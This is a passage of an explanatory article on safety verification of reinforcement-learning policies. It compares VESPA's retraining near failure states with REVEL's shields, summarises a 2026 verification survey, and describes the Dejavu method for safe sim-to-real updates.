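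| | CartPole, steps proved safe | MountainCarContinuous, runs with a full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 63.8 | none |
| Retraining from normal starts | at least 85.2 | 46 of 60 |
| VESPA | at least 92.7 | 53 of 60 |

Most of the improvement came from training further and keeping the trees with the best proofs. Starting near failures added a smaller but useful gain, mainly in speed. On CartPole, VESPA reached a level after two rounds that the version without these starts needed ten rounds to match. The CartPole figures are lower bounds because the verifier often ran out of memory. This happened more often with VESPA, so the true difference may be larger.

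The longer proofs on CartPole came with a drop in the average score from 496 to 423 out of 500. The score counts the steps before a failure, so the retrained trees failed sooner on average in full-length episodes. König and colleagues think this is probably because retraining episodes ended at step 200, so the trees had no practice beyond that point. The median score was still 492, so a minority of the runs account for most of the drop. On MountainCarContinuous, the average score rose from 84 to 92.

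Retraining made the CartPole trees safer, but only for about the first 90 steps. A proof over a fixed number of steps does not train the learner to behave well afterwards, so a designer who looked only at the proofs would have judged the retrained trees safer without seeing this limit.

### Practising close to failure

VESPA puts the agent in states from which its current policy is about to fail. On CartPole, the pole is ten steps from falling, and the agent learns from a penalty of 100 for each fall. This is harmless in a simulator, where a new episode can begin at any angle and speed. On a real machine, someone would have to bring the pole or the car close to an accident thousands of times and let many of the accidents happen, and REVEL is designed to prevent such episodes.

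This protection limits what REVEL's network can learn. The network has no experience outside the invariant, and inside it the shield corrects the unsafe actions it proposes. It may therefore never learn to avoid danger on its own, so removing the shield after training would be unwise. A tree that VESPA has fully verified can run without a monitor or a backup program, and its training included the situations in which it used to fail.

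### Post-training verification in 2026

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates tools that check single decisions from tools that check whole runs. A check of a single decision might test whether a robot with noisy sensors could ever choose to drive forwards when an obstacle is straight ahead. Standard neural network verifiers can do this without a model of the environment. Most of the tools the survey compares check single decisions, and only three handle more than one step.

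Checking single decisions is the most mature part of the field, but it can't establish the kind of safety that REVEL proves. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors build up over a long run. For whole runs, the number of states to check grows rapidly, and researchers have no standard benchmarks for comparing their tools. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling motion, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time.

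Some tools map all the states in which a policy chooses an unsafe action, instead of reporting a single failure. Such a map could show where to retrain, as VESPA's traced-back regions do. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and another that accepts a small error rate found about the same share in 0.3 seconds.

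Policies with memory are harder to verify because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what happened before, so a verifier has to work out which memories are possible. Teams of agents make this even harder. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also hard to verify because their calculations don't break up into the linear pieces that many verifiers rely on.

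Zhu and colleagues built shields for 15 continuous systems in 2019, and REVEL and VELM have since used them on continuous tasks. The survey understates this record when it says that shields have so far worked mainly in small tasks with discrete states.

### When a proof at the end is enough

When verification waits until after training, nobody has to write a safe program before learning begins, and no monitor restricts what the agent can try. A robot can try both sides of an obstacle, whereas one trained with REVEL may never leave the side its first program took. The designer also needs only one successful proof. Building a shield for each network took Zhu and colleagues at most about 20 minutes, while REVEL's repeated shield updates took hours for most of its tasks.

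When a program is verified only after training, the proof may never succeed. VESPA ended every CartPole run without a full proof, which leaves the designer with a trained policy but no certificate for it. Inductive synthesis reduces this risk because it can succeed even if the network is unsafe, as long as some simple program is provably safe. REVEL, by contrast, has a verified program from the start of training, so an unsuccessful update wastes only time.

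A proof after training is enough if all the dangerous learning takes place in simulation, the policy stops changing once it is in use, and the verifier's model covers the behaviour of the real machine. A cruise controller with fixed weights could meet these conditions. The training simulator can be fairly crude, since its errors affect only how well the policy drives, but errors in the verifier's model can invalidate the proof.

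*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) says that designers of high-stakes systems rarely train policies where they will use them, because training in simulation is safer and much cheaper. That makes certifying only the final policy a reasonable default. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since simulators can't capture every complex situation. If a policy keeps learning after it is installed, the proof for the old version doesn't cover the new one.

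Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, continues updating a policy without letting it explore on the real system. It requires a safe policy already running there. A new candidate trains in simulation, and Dejavu estimates its cost on the real system from recorded runs of the current policy. It gives more weight to runs whose actions the candidate would have been more likely than the current policy to choose. If the current policy takes an action 20% of the time and the candidate would take it 40% of the time, that step doubles the run's weight. Ten such steps multiply it by 1,024, so a few runs dominate the estimate. The candidate therefore has to stay close to the current policy, or the test will need an impractical amount of data.

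Dejavu installs the candidate only if an upper bound on its expected cost is below the limit. A poor simulator makes candidates harder to approve but doesn't weaken the guarantee. To cover an unlimited number of updates, the method divides a total error probability among the tests. With a total of 5%, the simplest version allows 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5%.

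If the initial policy is safe and the weights stay below a preset cap, there is at least a 95% probability that every policy run on the real system is safe. This is a weaker form of safety throughout training, because it only limits average cost and individual accidents remain possible. It also requires a safe initial policy, which is unnecessary when only the final policy is certified.
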